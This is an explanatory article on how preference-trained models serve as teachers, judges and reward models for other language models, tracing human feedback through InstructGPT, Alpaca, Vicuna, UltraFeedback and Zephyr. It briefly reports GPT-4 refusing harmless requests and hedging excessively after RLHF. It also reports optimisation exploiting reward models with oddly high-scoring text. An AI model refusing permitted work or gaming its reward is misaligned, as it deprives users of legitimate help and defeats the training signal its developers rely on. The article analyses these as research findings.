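# Secondhand human feedback in AI training: aligned models as teachers, judges and reward models

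## How preference training works and where models stand in for human raters

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text well but answers requests unreliably. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Much of post-training is preference training, in which developers collect judgments about which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. These recorded judgments are called preference data. When people make the judgments and the model is trained on them with reinforcement learning, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

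Human judgments cost money and take time, so many developers now use another language model to write the answers used in training or to judge them. That model has often had preference training itself. If so, the opinions of the people who rated its answers may carry over into the new model, even if the new model's training set contains no human comparisons. This influence is secondhand human feedback, as distinct from direct human feedback, which is part of the pipeline's own training set.

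### RLHF, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) gave RLHF for assistants its best-known form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

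Next, for each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, a contractor ranked four to nine answers that the models had written. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

One of the paper's prompts, used here as a running example, asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin among the unknowns, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. This hedged reply is answer A. GPT-3's reply is too weak for a useful comparison, so answer B is invented: "The pumpkin bursts."

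B is better on the facts, since Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. But they had told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. Contractors may have favoured hedged answers, which would have trained the model to hedge. So suppose the rater chooses A.

A reward model turns a large pile of such choices into a function that gives any answer a number. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

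$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(A)}$ gives the second form. Only the gap between the scores counts. If three raters in four would pick A, the gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, and the scores could as well be 1.1 and 0 as 101.1 and 100.

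To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over all the comparisons. For the cannonball pair, equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.1 in A's favour gives 0.29, and the same gap in B's favour gives 1.39, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of the contractors who supplied their training comparisons 72.4% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with one another (72.6%).

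The last step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without some restraint this goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it was fitted on, and optimisation will find odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. They maximise the average of

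$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability under the demonstration-trained model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. If training has made answer A ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3 times $\beta$, and A's reward has to offset it.

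Judged by the contractors' preferences, the procedure worked well. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Later pipelines often use two shortcuts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single training stage, which fits the model to the comparisons using a loss that aims at the same optimum. The second, best-of-n selection, samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to train on.

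### Teacher, judge, reward model

The pressure to replace people with models is mostly financial. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a leading model at under a cent. A model can replace people at three points, and the cannonball prompt can illustrate each one.

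A teacher is a model whose written answers another model, the student, learns to imitate. It replaces the contractors who wrote demonstrations. The developer sends the cannonball prompt to a preference-trained model, gets answer A back, and adds both to the student's training set. Training then raises the probability the student gives to each successive word of A. The dataset contains only the prompt and a rather evasive answer, with no answer B, verdict or score. The evasiveness may still come from rankings that contractors once made for the teacher. Of the ways models replace people in this process, this one has gone furthest. Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human demonstrations as instruction data. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each word.

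A judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers in place of human raters. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. It must then give a short explanation, followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Suppose the judge picks A for the cannonball pair. The developer stores that verdict in the same format as a human one and, as before, uses it to train with a reward model or with DPO. This is called AI feedback, or RLAIF, a term that comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where the judge compared answers against written principles.

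The judge may have chosen A because its own preference training left it with a lean towards hedging. But the prompt also asks for depth and detail, and A has much more of both than "The pumpkin bursts", so that may be the reason instead. A single verdict isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

A reward model stands in for raters even in ordinary RLHF, since nobody has to read the answers produced in the last step. InstructGPT still counts as direct feedback, because the comparisons behind its reward model belonged to the same pipeline. The feedback becomes secondhand when a second team downloads a finished reward model and trains its own student on the scores. If answer A scores 1.1 and answer B scores 0, training shifts the student towards A. The second team hired no raters and may never have seen the comparisons. According to Lambert, many newcomers work this way, or with AI feedback,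 because collecting human data is so laborious. The builders of the reward model may themselves have fitted it to a judge model's labels, in which case any human comparisons were used earlier, to train the judge.

Researchers have known this for some time. In their survey of related work, Rafailov and colleagues described AI preference labels as coming from models that developers had fine-tuned with human feedback.

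Whether a model's labels depend on earlier human feedback affects how to read claims about these pipelines. Model labels are cheaper than human ones, but if they are good only because somebody else once paid for tens of thousands of human comparisons, a developer who reports replacing raters with a model seems to be reusing human labour more than replacing it. A judge model that shares its raters' fondness for hedging also can't serve as an independent check on it, and Lambert lists flattery of the user and verbosity among the biases that can pass from preference data into the final model. The judgments behind InstructGPT came from contractors who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. If such a model teaches or judges other models, the opinions of those few dozen people could end up in products whose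 makers never hired them.

### What counts as human feedback, and how to record it

People contribute to a language model in several easily confused ways, and InstructGPT used four of them. The first was preference comparisons. The second was demonstrations, which record what someone wrote but not a choice between alternatives. The third was written principles and prompts, which for InstructGPT were the instructions to contractors; a judge's prompt or a constitution would also fall into this category. The fourth was GPT-3's ordinary pretraining text, most of it written by people who were not thinking about training an assistant.

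The question of secondhand feedback concerns the preference comparisons, and the other inputs matter mainly as rival explanations. A base model might make a decent judge because its pretraining text is full of people praising and criticising each other's writing. That is a kind of human influence, but it doesn't come from people ranking answers. The inputs also overlap. The contractors' comparisons partly reflected the written instruction to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose among versions of their demonstration-trained model, so the comparisons influenced even that model.

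An audit of a pipeline can then give one of four entries, depending on what its documentation shows.

| Entry | What the documentation shows | The cannonball case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Human comparisons in the pipeline's own training set | Hired raters chose A over B, and the developer trained on their choices |
| Secondhand | Answers, labels or scores from a model whose own training used human comparisons | A preference-trained model wrote A or chose it, or a borrowed reward model scored it higher |
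| None found | Every teacher, judge and reward model has a name and a known lineage, with no human comparisons in it | A base model chose A |
| Not disclosed | A gap where a model or dataset ought to be | An unnamed "strong model" chose A |

A pipeline can count as both "direct" and "secondhand", and many developers mix human and AI labels. "Secondhand" means only that human feedback has an indirect route into the model, and it takes experiments to measure how much gets through. The label is "none found" rather than "none" because a base model's pretraining text may include chatbot answers that nobody marked as such.

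The audit has to identify who wrote the answers as well as who chose between them. Lambert describes preference pairs that can be made without a person or a judge model comparing the answers. For example, a developer asks a model for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, asks again without that condition, and stores the first poem as the better answer to the stricter request. But if a preference-trained model wrote the two poems, the student still learns from its writing, so the audit entry is "secondhand".

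Secondhand feedback can also be called "laundered" because human judgments pass through a chain of models and nobody counts the result as human feedback. The term doesn't imply any intent to conceal. Many papers name the models they used as teachers and judges, and readers can usually use those names to trace part of the chain.

According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data behind the latest, most advanced models is unknown, and the leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

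## Training on answers written by preference-trained models

Researchers who train a student model on another model's answers usually name the teacher, so teachers are easier to trace through documents than judges or reward models. The teachers of the open chat models of 2022 and 2023 were mostly OpenAI models, whose human feedback came from a few dozen contractors.

### The people who ranked answers for InstructGPT

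Ouyang and colleagues found these contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and gave them a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. The researchers also flagged and ranked the texts themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time. Because people with very different preferences were less likely to be hired, InstructGPT partly learned the researchers' own preferences.

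For each prompt, a contractor first gave each answer a separate overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the answers, with ties for those that seemed equally good. OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

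*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a paper about training with very little human labelling, includes a table of human annotations that lists 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 preferences for InstructGPT. The preference figure counts prompts, each of which yielded six to 36 pairs, so the total was between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties. The same column lists 1,418,091 preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat, an assistant model from Meta. That is about forty times the InstructGPT figure, though much of the gap may come from the difference in units. The demonstration figure overstates the human work, because OpenAI often built several training examples from one contractor's instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked examples.

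### Three teachers that share a name

Most outside researchers who used an InstructGPT model as a teacher used text-davinci-001, 002 or 003, which OpenAI sold through its API, rather than the exact model from the InstructGPT paper. They often called all three "InstructGPT", although OpenAI had trained them differently.

OpenAI described how it trained the text-davinci models on a web page called "Model index for researchers", which it later took down. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of summarisation, quotes the relevant lines. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with FeedME, its name for supervised training on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It made text-davinci-003 by RLHF with reward models, as in the InstructGPT paper. The index also listed text-davinci-001 as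 a FeedME model, though some researchers describe it only as trained on demonstrations.

It would be easy to conclude that only text-davinci-003 can pass on human preferences, since the other two never met a reward model. But the 7-out-of-7 rule is itself a way of training on human judgments. Suppose a model answers the cannonball question with a hedge 30% of the time and bluntly 70% of the time. Raters give full marks to 40% of the hedged answers and to 10% of the blunt ones. Out of 100 samples, 12 hedged answers and 7 blunt ones survive, so hedging now makes up 63% of the training set. In general, if $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$, and $a(y)$ is the probability that a rater gives it full marks, the surviving answers follow

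$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,a(y')}$$

A model that imitates the survivors well will hedge about twice as often as before.

Strictly, a mark out of 7 is not a comparison, but if raters marked several answers to the same prompt, the marks show which answers they preferred. The OpenAI index doesn't say whether they did. *SuperHF* (2023), a study of alternatives to reinforcement learning, used comparisons more clearly in its own version of FeedME. It trained a model on the chosen answers from 49,516 preference pairs and discarded the rejected ones. For a student of text-davinci-001 or 002, "secondhand" seems the right entry, with a note that the human judgments were used to filter the teacher's training answers.

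OpenAI did not publish how many human judgments it used to train text-davinci-003, and the table in *SALMON* has question marks in both columns for this model. The 33,207 rankings were used to train the model in the InstructGPT paper, and it is not publicly known how many more the commercial model used.

### Self-Instruct, a pipeline with no raters behind it

Many of these projects borrowed a method that was first used without a preference-trained teacher. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions using examples it had written itself. They generated the examples with "davinci", the largest version of the base model.

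Self-Instruct started with 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with one worked example. The researchers then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two the model had produced earlier, and had it continue the list. Further prompts had the model identify which new tasks were classification tasks and write inputs and outputs for all of them. Simple rules removed malformed items and any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one. This left 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

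The audit entry is "none found" because nobody ranked answers, and no reward model or preference-trained judge chose between them. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, too early for its pretraining text to contain ChatGPT's answers.

One of the researchers checked 200 examples from the data and found only 58% of the outputs acceptable. Even so, training GPT-3 on the data improved it greatly. On 119 unfamiliar language tasks, scored by word overlap with reference answers, GPT-3 went from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for text-davinci-001. On a separate set of 252 everyday requests, human evaluators found the trained model's answers acceptable only 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001's, though text-davinci-002 and 003 did better.

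A base model can learn much of what people want from an assistant, such as attempting the task and stopping when it is done, from examples produced without any ranking of answers. So a student model that follows instructions well hasn't necessarily inherited anybody's preferences from a preference-trained teacher.

In a variant that falls into a different audit category, Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs, and trained GPT-3 again. Human evaluators rated the result 10% better. The improvement could come from text-davinci-003's preference training, but also from its training on human demonstrations or its newer base model. About 42% of the original outputs were unacceptable, so replacing wrong answers with right ones may explain much of the gain.

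### Alpaca and Vicuna

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, made the same substitution from the start. They took the 175 seed tasks, simplified the procedure, and used text-davinci-003 to write both the new instructions and the answers. The resulting 52,000 examples cost less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

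Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and the developers were judging their own model. They called the evaluation preliminary, but the result surprised them. For about $600, they had built a model they could hardly distinguish, on these prompts, from one built with an undisclosed amount of paid human judgment.

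Alpaca's recipe lists 175 human-written examples and no human comparisons. Its developers disclosed their use of text-davinci-003 in the first paragraph of the announcement, but the human comparisons used to train that model are in OpenAI's own records. Later descriptions can make this indirect use of human feedback harder to notice. In a list of models to compare against, *SuperHF* describes Alpaca's training data as "expert demonstrations from GPT-3.5", which a hurried reader could mistake for the work of human experts.

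LMSYS, a group of students and faculty at several universities, released Vicuna two and a half weeks later. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. LMSYS computed the training loss only on ChatGPT's replies, so the model learned to produce those replies, with the users' messages as context.

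Vicuna's data passed through two more rounds of human selection. Users chose which conversations to post, and LMSYS removed some that it considered inappropriate or low-quality. Posting a conversation may express mild approval, but people also share a chatbot's funny mistakes. An auditor cannot check which was more common because LMSYS did not release the dataset. LMSYS also wrote that ChatGPT's training details "remain unclear". OpenAI had said that it used RLHF for ChatGPT, so the entry is "secondhand", but OpenAI has not disclosed the number of comparisons, who the raters were or what instructions they received.

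The two students differed in style, as their teachers did. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to text-davinci-003's shorter outputs. LMSYS found Vicuna's answers more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's. Since both students started from LLaMA, this suggests that they learned style as well as content from their teachers. The comparison doesn't show where the teachers got their style. ChatGPT's raters may have preferred longer answers, or its demonstrations may have been longer.

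### How the students' makers counted human labour

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) were early to point out, in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, that models such as Alpaca and Vicuna "indirectly inherit the dependence" on intensive human supervision, because they rely on teachers that needed it. They had a reason to stress this, since their own method, SELF-ALIGN, started from a base model and they were advertising its independence from models like ChatGPT. They were right about where the student models came from, but they did not measure how much the students had inherited.

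Their comparison table shows how hard it is to count supervision. It lists 52,000 annotations for Alpaca, all of them answers written by text-davinci-003, and 77,000 for InstructGPT, which it attributes to users and annotators. The 77,000 matches the sum of InstructGPT's demonstration prompts, its ranking prompts and the 31,144 prompts from its reinforcement-learning stage, but no human labelled that last group. The human comparisons used to train Alpaca's teacher appear on a different line, as a question mark. Alpaca's row therefore suggests that it needed about two-thirds as much supervision as InstructGPT, when it actually needed 175 human-written examples plus whatever supervision OpenAI had used for text-davinci-003.

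*SALMON*, from the same group later that year, leaves distilled models (those trained on a teacher model's outputs) out of the table altogether. This avoids mixing human labels with model answers, but it also omits the models whose human supervision is hardest to see.

### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

The name "Self-Instruct" no longer implies that a base model wrote the training data, as one did for Wang and colleagues in 2022. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a paper on producing instruction data more efficiently, compares a new method with Self-Instruct and runs each with two teachers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Meta's assistant version of an open model) and "ChatGPT API". All four students start from the base model Llama-3-8B, so two of them learn from a post-trained version of the same model. An auditor therefore has to look up the teacher each time, whatever the recipe is called. Even then, "ChatGPT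 API" does not identify a specific model, because OpenAI has sold many models under the ChatGPT name.

Set out with the audit entries, the declared cases look like this:

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Human judgments behind the writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, original | Base GPT-3 | None known | None found |
| Self-Instruct, rewritten outputs | text-davinci-003 | Comparisons, number undisclosed | Secondhand |
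| Unnatural Instructions, a parallel dataset that Wang and colleagues describe | text-davinci-002 | Samples with top marks, number undisclosed | Secondhand, through a filter |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | Comparisons, number undisclosed | Secondhand |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | RLHF, details undisclosed | Secondhand |

All of these developers named their teacher. Undeclared teachers are a much harder problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of secretly copying Claude on an industrial scale. It claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over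 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) presented this as Anthropic's account, and it is still safest to treat it that way. Anthropic says it identified the firms with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It did not publish the logs with its statement, and it used the same statement to argue for export controls on chips. The totals also depend on how Anthropic sorted the traffic, because by its account the resellers mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. Only the accused firms would know how many of Claude's answers in these exchanges ended up in a training set.

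If the allegations are true, several leading Chinese models were trained on Claude's answers. Sun and colleagues' 2023 table lists RLHF among the methods used to train Claude, so those models would also count as having received human feedback secondhand. But most of the alleged traffic concerned coding, tool use and multi-step tasks. A student model can learn a lot from such answers about what makes a program run, but rather little about what raters liked.

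Anthropic says that some prompts in the alleged DeepSeek campaign asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which made it work as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Any preferences Claude had picked up from human raters could then influence the student model. The rubric would limit this, since whoever wrote it decided what counted as good. The whole DeepSeek campaign made up about 1% of the alleged exchanges, and Anthropic did not say how much of it was grading.

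Anthropic also claims that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a student only sees the teacher's answers to the prompts that the student's developer sends. If those prompts are all about code, the student will rarely see Claude refuse anything, so it has little chance to learn when to refuse. Two students could therefore learn very different things from the same teacher, even if they have the same audit entry.

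Distillation is an ordinary technique, despite the legal argument. In the same statement, Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. One company then owns both teacher and student, and may well hold the original human comparisons. To trace the human feedback behind the small model, an outsider would still need to know the history of the large one.

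### From ancestry to influence

An auditor can use documents to trace which model's answers were used to train another, but not to determine how much the teacher's preference training affected the student. For Alpaca, that would require knowing how it would have turned out if text-davinci-003 had been trained on demonstrations alone, and OpenAI never released such a version.

If a LLaMA model trained on text-davinci-003's answers hedges about the cannonball, the hedging may come from the contractors' rankings, from cautious writing in their demonstrations, or from LLaMA's pretraining text. The model's lineage is the same in all three cases, so we can't identify the source from the lineage alone.

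Counting examples doesn't help much either, because human preferences don't affect all of Alpaca's 52,000 training answers equally. When Taori and colleagues asked Alpaca for the capital of Tanzania, it wrongly answered Dar es Salaam. Raters' tastes have little bearing on the right answer to that question, but they could affect almost every sentence of a reply to someone asking for advice. To measure the influence, researchers have to keep the prompts and the student fixed and change only the teacher's preference training.

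## Training on scores from preference-trained judges

A judge adds less text to a training set than a teacher does, and often adds only a score. But the scores determine which answers the student becomes more or less likely to give, so a judge's preferences can affect the student even when the data contains none of the judge's writing.

UltraFeedback, a dataset of about a million such marks, made this kind of training popular among open-source developers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge because they wanted a large, varied preference dataset without the cost of human raters. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wave of models trained with DPO. Its makers listed every model that wrote answers for it, so an auditor can trace its origins further than those of most similar datasets.

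### How GPT-4 rated the answers

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, the site that also supplied Vicuna's conversations, and the rest included trick questions, questions with false premises and standard language tasks. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. To vary the answers further, they began each request with a short principle, such as an instruction to be honest. They wrote one principle for each quality they cared about and had GPT-4 write ten more. This produced 255,864 answers.

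GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each quality, it received a written scale defining each score. It scored all four answers to an instruction in one request, because separate requests might have led to inconsistent standards. It also had to give a rationale for each score.

Each answer's overall score is the average of its four ratings, and any two answers to the same prompt with different scores make a preference pair. Four answers can form six pairs, so the dataset could have produced about 384,000. Cui and colleagues report 340,025, and ties probably account for most of the difference. The largest human-labelled dataset they compare it with, Anthropic's helpfulness judgments, has 118,263.

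Here is how the two cannonball answers might do under this procedure. The ratings are invented.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the hedged reply | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| B, "The pumpkin bursts." | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |

A wins only because of the honesty rating. On the other three qualities alone, B would win by 3.67 to 3.33. Cui and colleagues define honesty as knowing what one does and doesn't know, and expressing uncertainty accordingly. They decided to make it a quarter of the score. That decision is a human influence on the student, but it belongs with written principles and prompts because nobody compared two answers. If GPT-4's own preference training also taught it to prefer hedged answers, that preference could have raised A's honesty rating from 4 to 5, and the dataset wouldn't show whether it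 had.

### Who wrote the answers

The 17 models in the pool have quite different training histories. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a chat model trained on UltraFeedback, includes a table that labels many of them by training method. That table and what the developers of Alpaca, Vicuna and UltraLM disclosed allow a rough sorting.

| Training | Models in the pool | Number |
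|---|---|---|
| RLHF on human comparisons | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA2-Chat in three sizes | 5 |
| Imitation of a known preference-trained teacher | UltraLM in two sizes, Vicuna, Alpaca | 4 |
| Imitation of another model, according to Tunstall and colleagues | WizardLM in three sizes, MPT-Chat, Falcon-Instruct | 5 |
| Unresolved | Bard, StarChat, Pythia-12B | 3 |

The third row is less certain than the first two because Tunstall and colleagues mark these models as distilled without naming the teachers, and they tested a smaller version of MPT-Chat than the one in the pool. In the last row, Pythia-12B may well be a base model, since Cui and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the Pythia base models. If so, its answers would count as "none found". Bard was Google's chatbot, and StarChat is a coding assistant.

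The doubtful cases make little difference to the dataset as a whole. If we count only the nine models in the first two rows and assume each model was equally likely to be drawn, the chance that none of an instruction's four answers came from those nine is 70 in 2,380, or about 3%. So around 97% of the instructions have at least one answer from a model with a documented link to human comparisons, and about 79% have one from a model that had RLHF itself.

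These models probably also wrote a disproportionate share of the winning answers. Cui and colleagues found that the GPT models had the highest average ratings on all four qualities. They also noticed that the LLaMA2-Chat models did well on honesty and attributed this to RLHF, though they didn't test that explanation. If it is correct, the preferences of Meta's raters influenced which answers GPT-4 rated highly.

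GPT-4 also rated its own answers. It probably answered about 24% of the instructions, and it rated each of those answers alongside three others.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the judge

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI shaped GPT-4's behaviour after pretraining mainly through RLHF, using the methods of Ouyang and colleagues. As with InstructGPT, the reward model learned from human rankings of the model's outputs.

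OpenAI does not disclose the number of rankings, the number of labellers or the full instructions they received. It cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of dataset construction and training method. The audit entry for UltraFeedback's ratings is therefore "secondhand", with the judge trained on an unknown number of human comparisons.

The same report also shows that GPT-4 reflects more than the average of its raters' opinions. OpenAI found that after RLHF an early version was still too cautious in some ways, refusing harmless requests and hedging excessively. To correct this, OpenAI added rule-based reward models, which were GPT-4 classifiers that sorted answers into categories using a rubric written by people. The categories included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal and an answer with disallowed content. OpenAI used these classifications as an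 extra reward, weighted to overcome "undesired preferences" in the reward model. It also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where the data conflicted with the rules.

For some factual errors, OpenAI generated comparisons without human labels. GPT-4 wrote an answer, listed any claims it had made up, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. OpenAI paired the original answer with the corrected one and added the pair to the reward model's training data, alongside human comparisons. GPT-4, the judge behind UltraFeedback, had therefore learned partly from AI feedback, and counting all of its reward model's training pairs as human feedback would overstate the human contribution.

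Some of GPT-4's skill as a judge must also come from pretraining. OpenAI found that the base model did as well on average as the RLHF version on multiple-choice exam questions. A judge that penalizes an answer for naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania probably relies on knowledge it had before anybody ranked its answers.

But pretraining can't explain everything. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large gains came after post-training. Cui and colleagues included every TruthfulQA question in UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's post-training may have mattered a good deal for those questions. They also had reference answers for those questions, which would have made GPT-4 rely less on its own judgment of what was true.

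Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers match its accuracy less well. The two had matched closely in the base model. This is a slight concern when GPT-4 judges whether other models express the right amount of uncertainty, although OpenAI measured GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, not its judgments of other models.

Cui and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 could imitate human annotators and listed this assumption as a limitation. In a small test, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges about as often as those judges agreed with one another. GPT-4 could have matched people's choices because of RLHF, pretraining or the written scales, so the agreement doesn't show where it learned its preferences.

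### Two routes into one dataset

Human preferences can enter UltraFeedback through the answers and through the ratings. Whether both routes matter depends on how a developer uses the data.

A student model trained to imitate the top-rated answers learns to write like the models that produced them, and GPT-4's ratings determine which models those are.

DPO trains on the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer, so the answers affect the model only in combination with their labels. If coin flips replaced GPT-4's ratings, each answer would be as likely to be labeled chosen as rejected. At the start of training, the updates toward and away from it would then cancel out on average, no matter who wrote it.

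But a judge can pass on the human raters' preferences without sharing them. Suppose a judge judges only correctness and ignores hedging. It compares an answer from a preference-trained model, which is correct 80% of the time and hedges 60% of the time, with an answer from another model, which is correct 40% of the time and hedges 20%. For simplicity, assume that hedging is unrelated to correctness within each model. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the judge picks one at random.

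The preference-trained model then wins 70% of the comparisons. Hedging appears in 48% of the chosen answers ($0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2$) and in 32% of the rejected ones ($0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2$). DPO would push the student towards hedging, although the judge never rewarded it.

Cui and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They included models of different sizes from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. This should weaken the link between style and quality, but it can't remove it entirely, because the two GPT models were near the top and the pool contained no weak GPT model.

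To separate the two routes, a researcher would have to replace either the judge or the writers of the answers, but not both at once. UltraFeedback has a single judge, so its ratings alone can't show how much of the human influence came from each route.

### Zephyr and "no human annotation"

Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr-7B. They aimed to turn the base model Mistral 7B into an assistant entirely through distillation, and they write in their abstract that the resulting model "requires no human annotation".

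In the first stage, Tunstall and colleagues used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5-turbo. When they trained on all of it, the student tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out such answers, fixed the capitalisation and kept about 200,000 conversations. The phrase is an unusually clear case of a student picking up its teacher's habit, though nobody has shown whether GPT-3.5-turbo learned it from rankings, demonstrations or something else.

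In the second stage, they trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each instruction, they used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

Human preferences could therefore reach Zephyr through the conversations in UltraChat, the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4's ratings. *Zephyr*'s comparison table of chat models lists "RLHF" as the alignment method for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues describe the careful and expensive collection of human feedback behind LLaMA2-Chat, whose answers are also in UltraFeedback. They were open about this lineage. Their claim is accurate if it means that they hired no annotators, but wrong if it means that a model can reach this standard without anyone collecting human preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, avoids the ambiguity by calling its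 approach "no-new-annotation".

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. LLaMA2-Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with extensive direct human feedback, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions of Mistral 7B to find out which stage of training had helped. A second test, AlpacaEval, measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

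| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Imitation of UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Imitation of UltraChat, then of UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Imitation of UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

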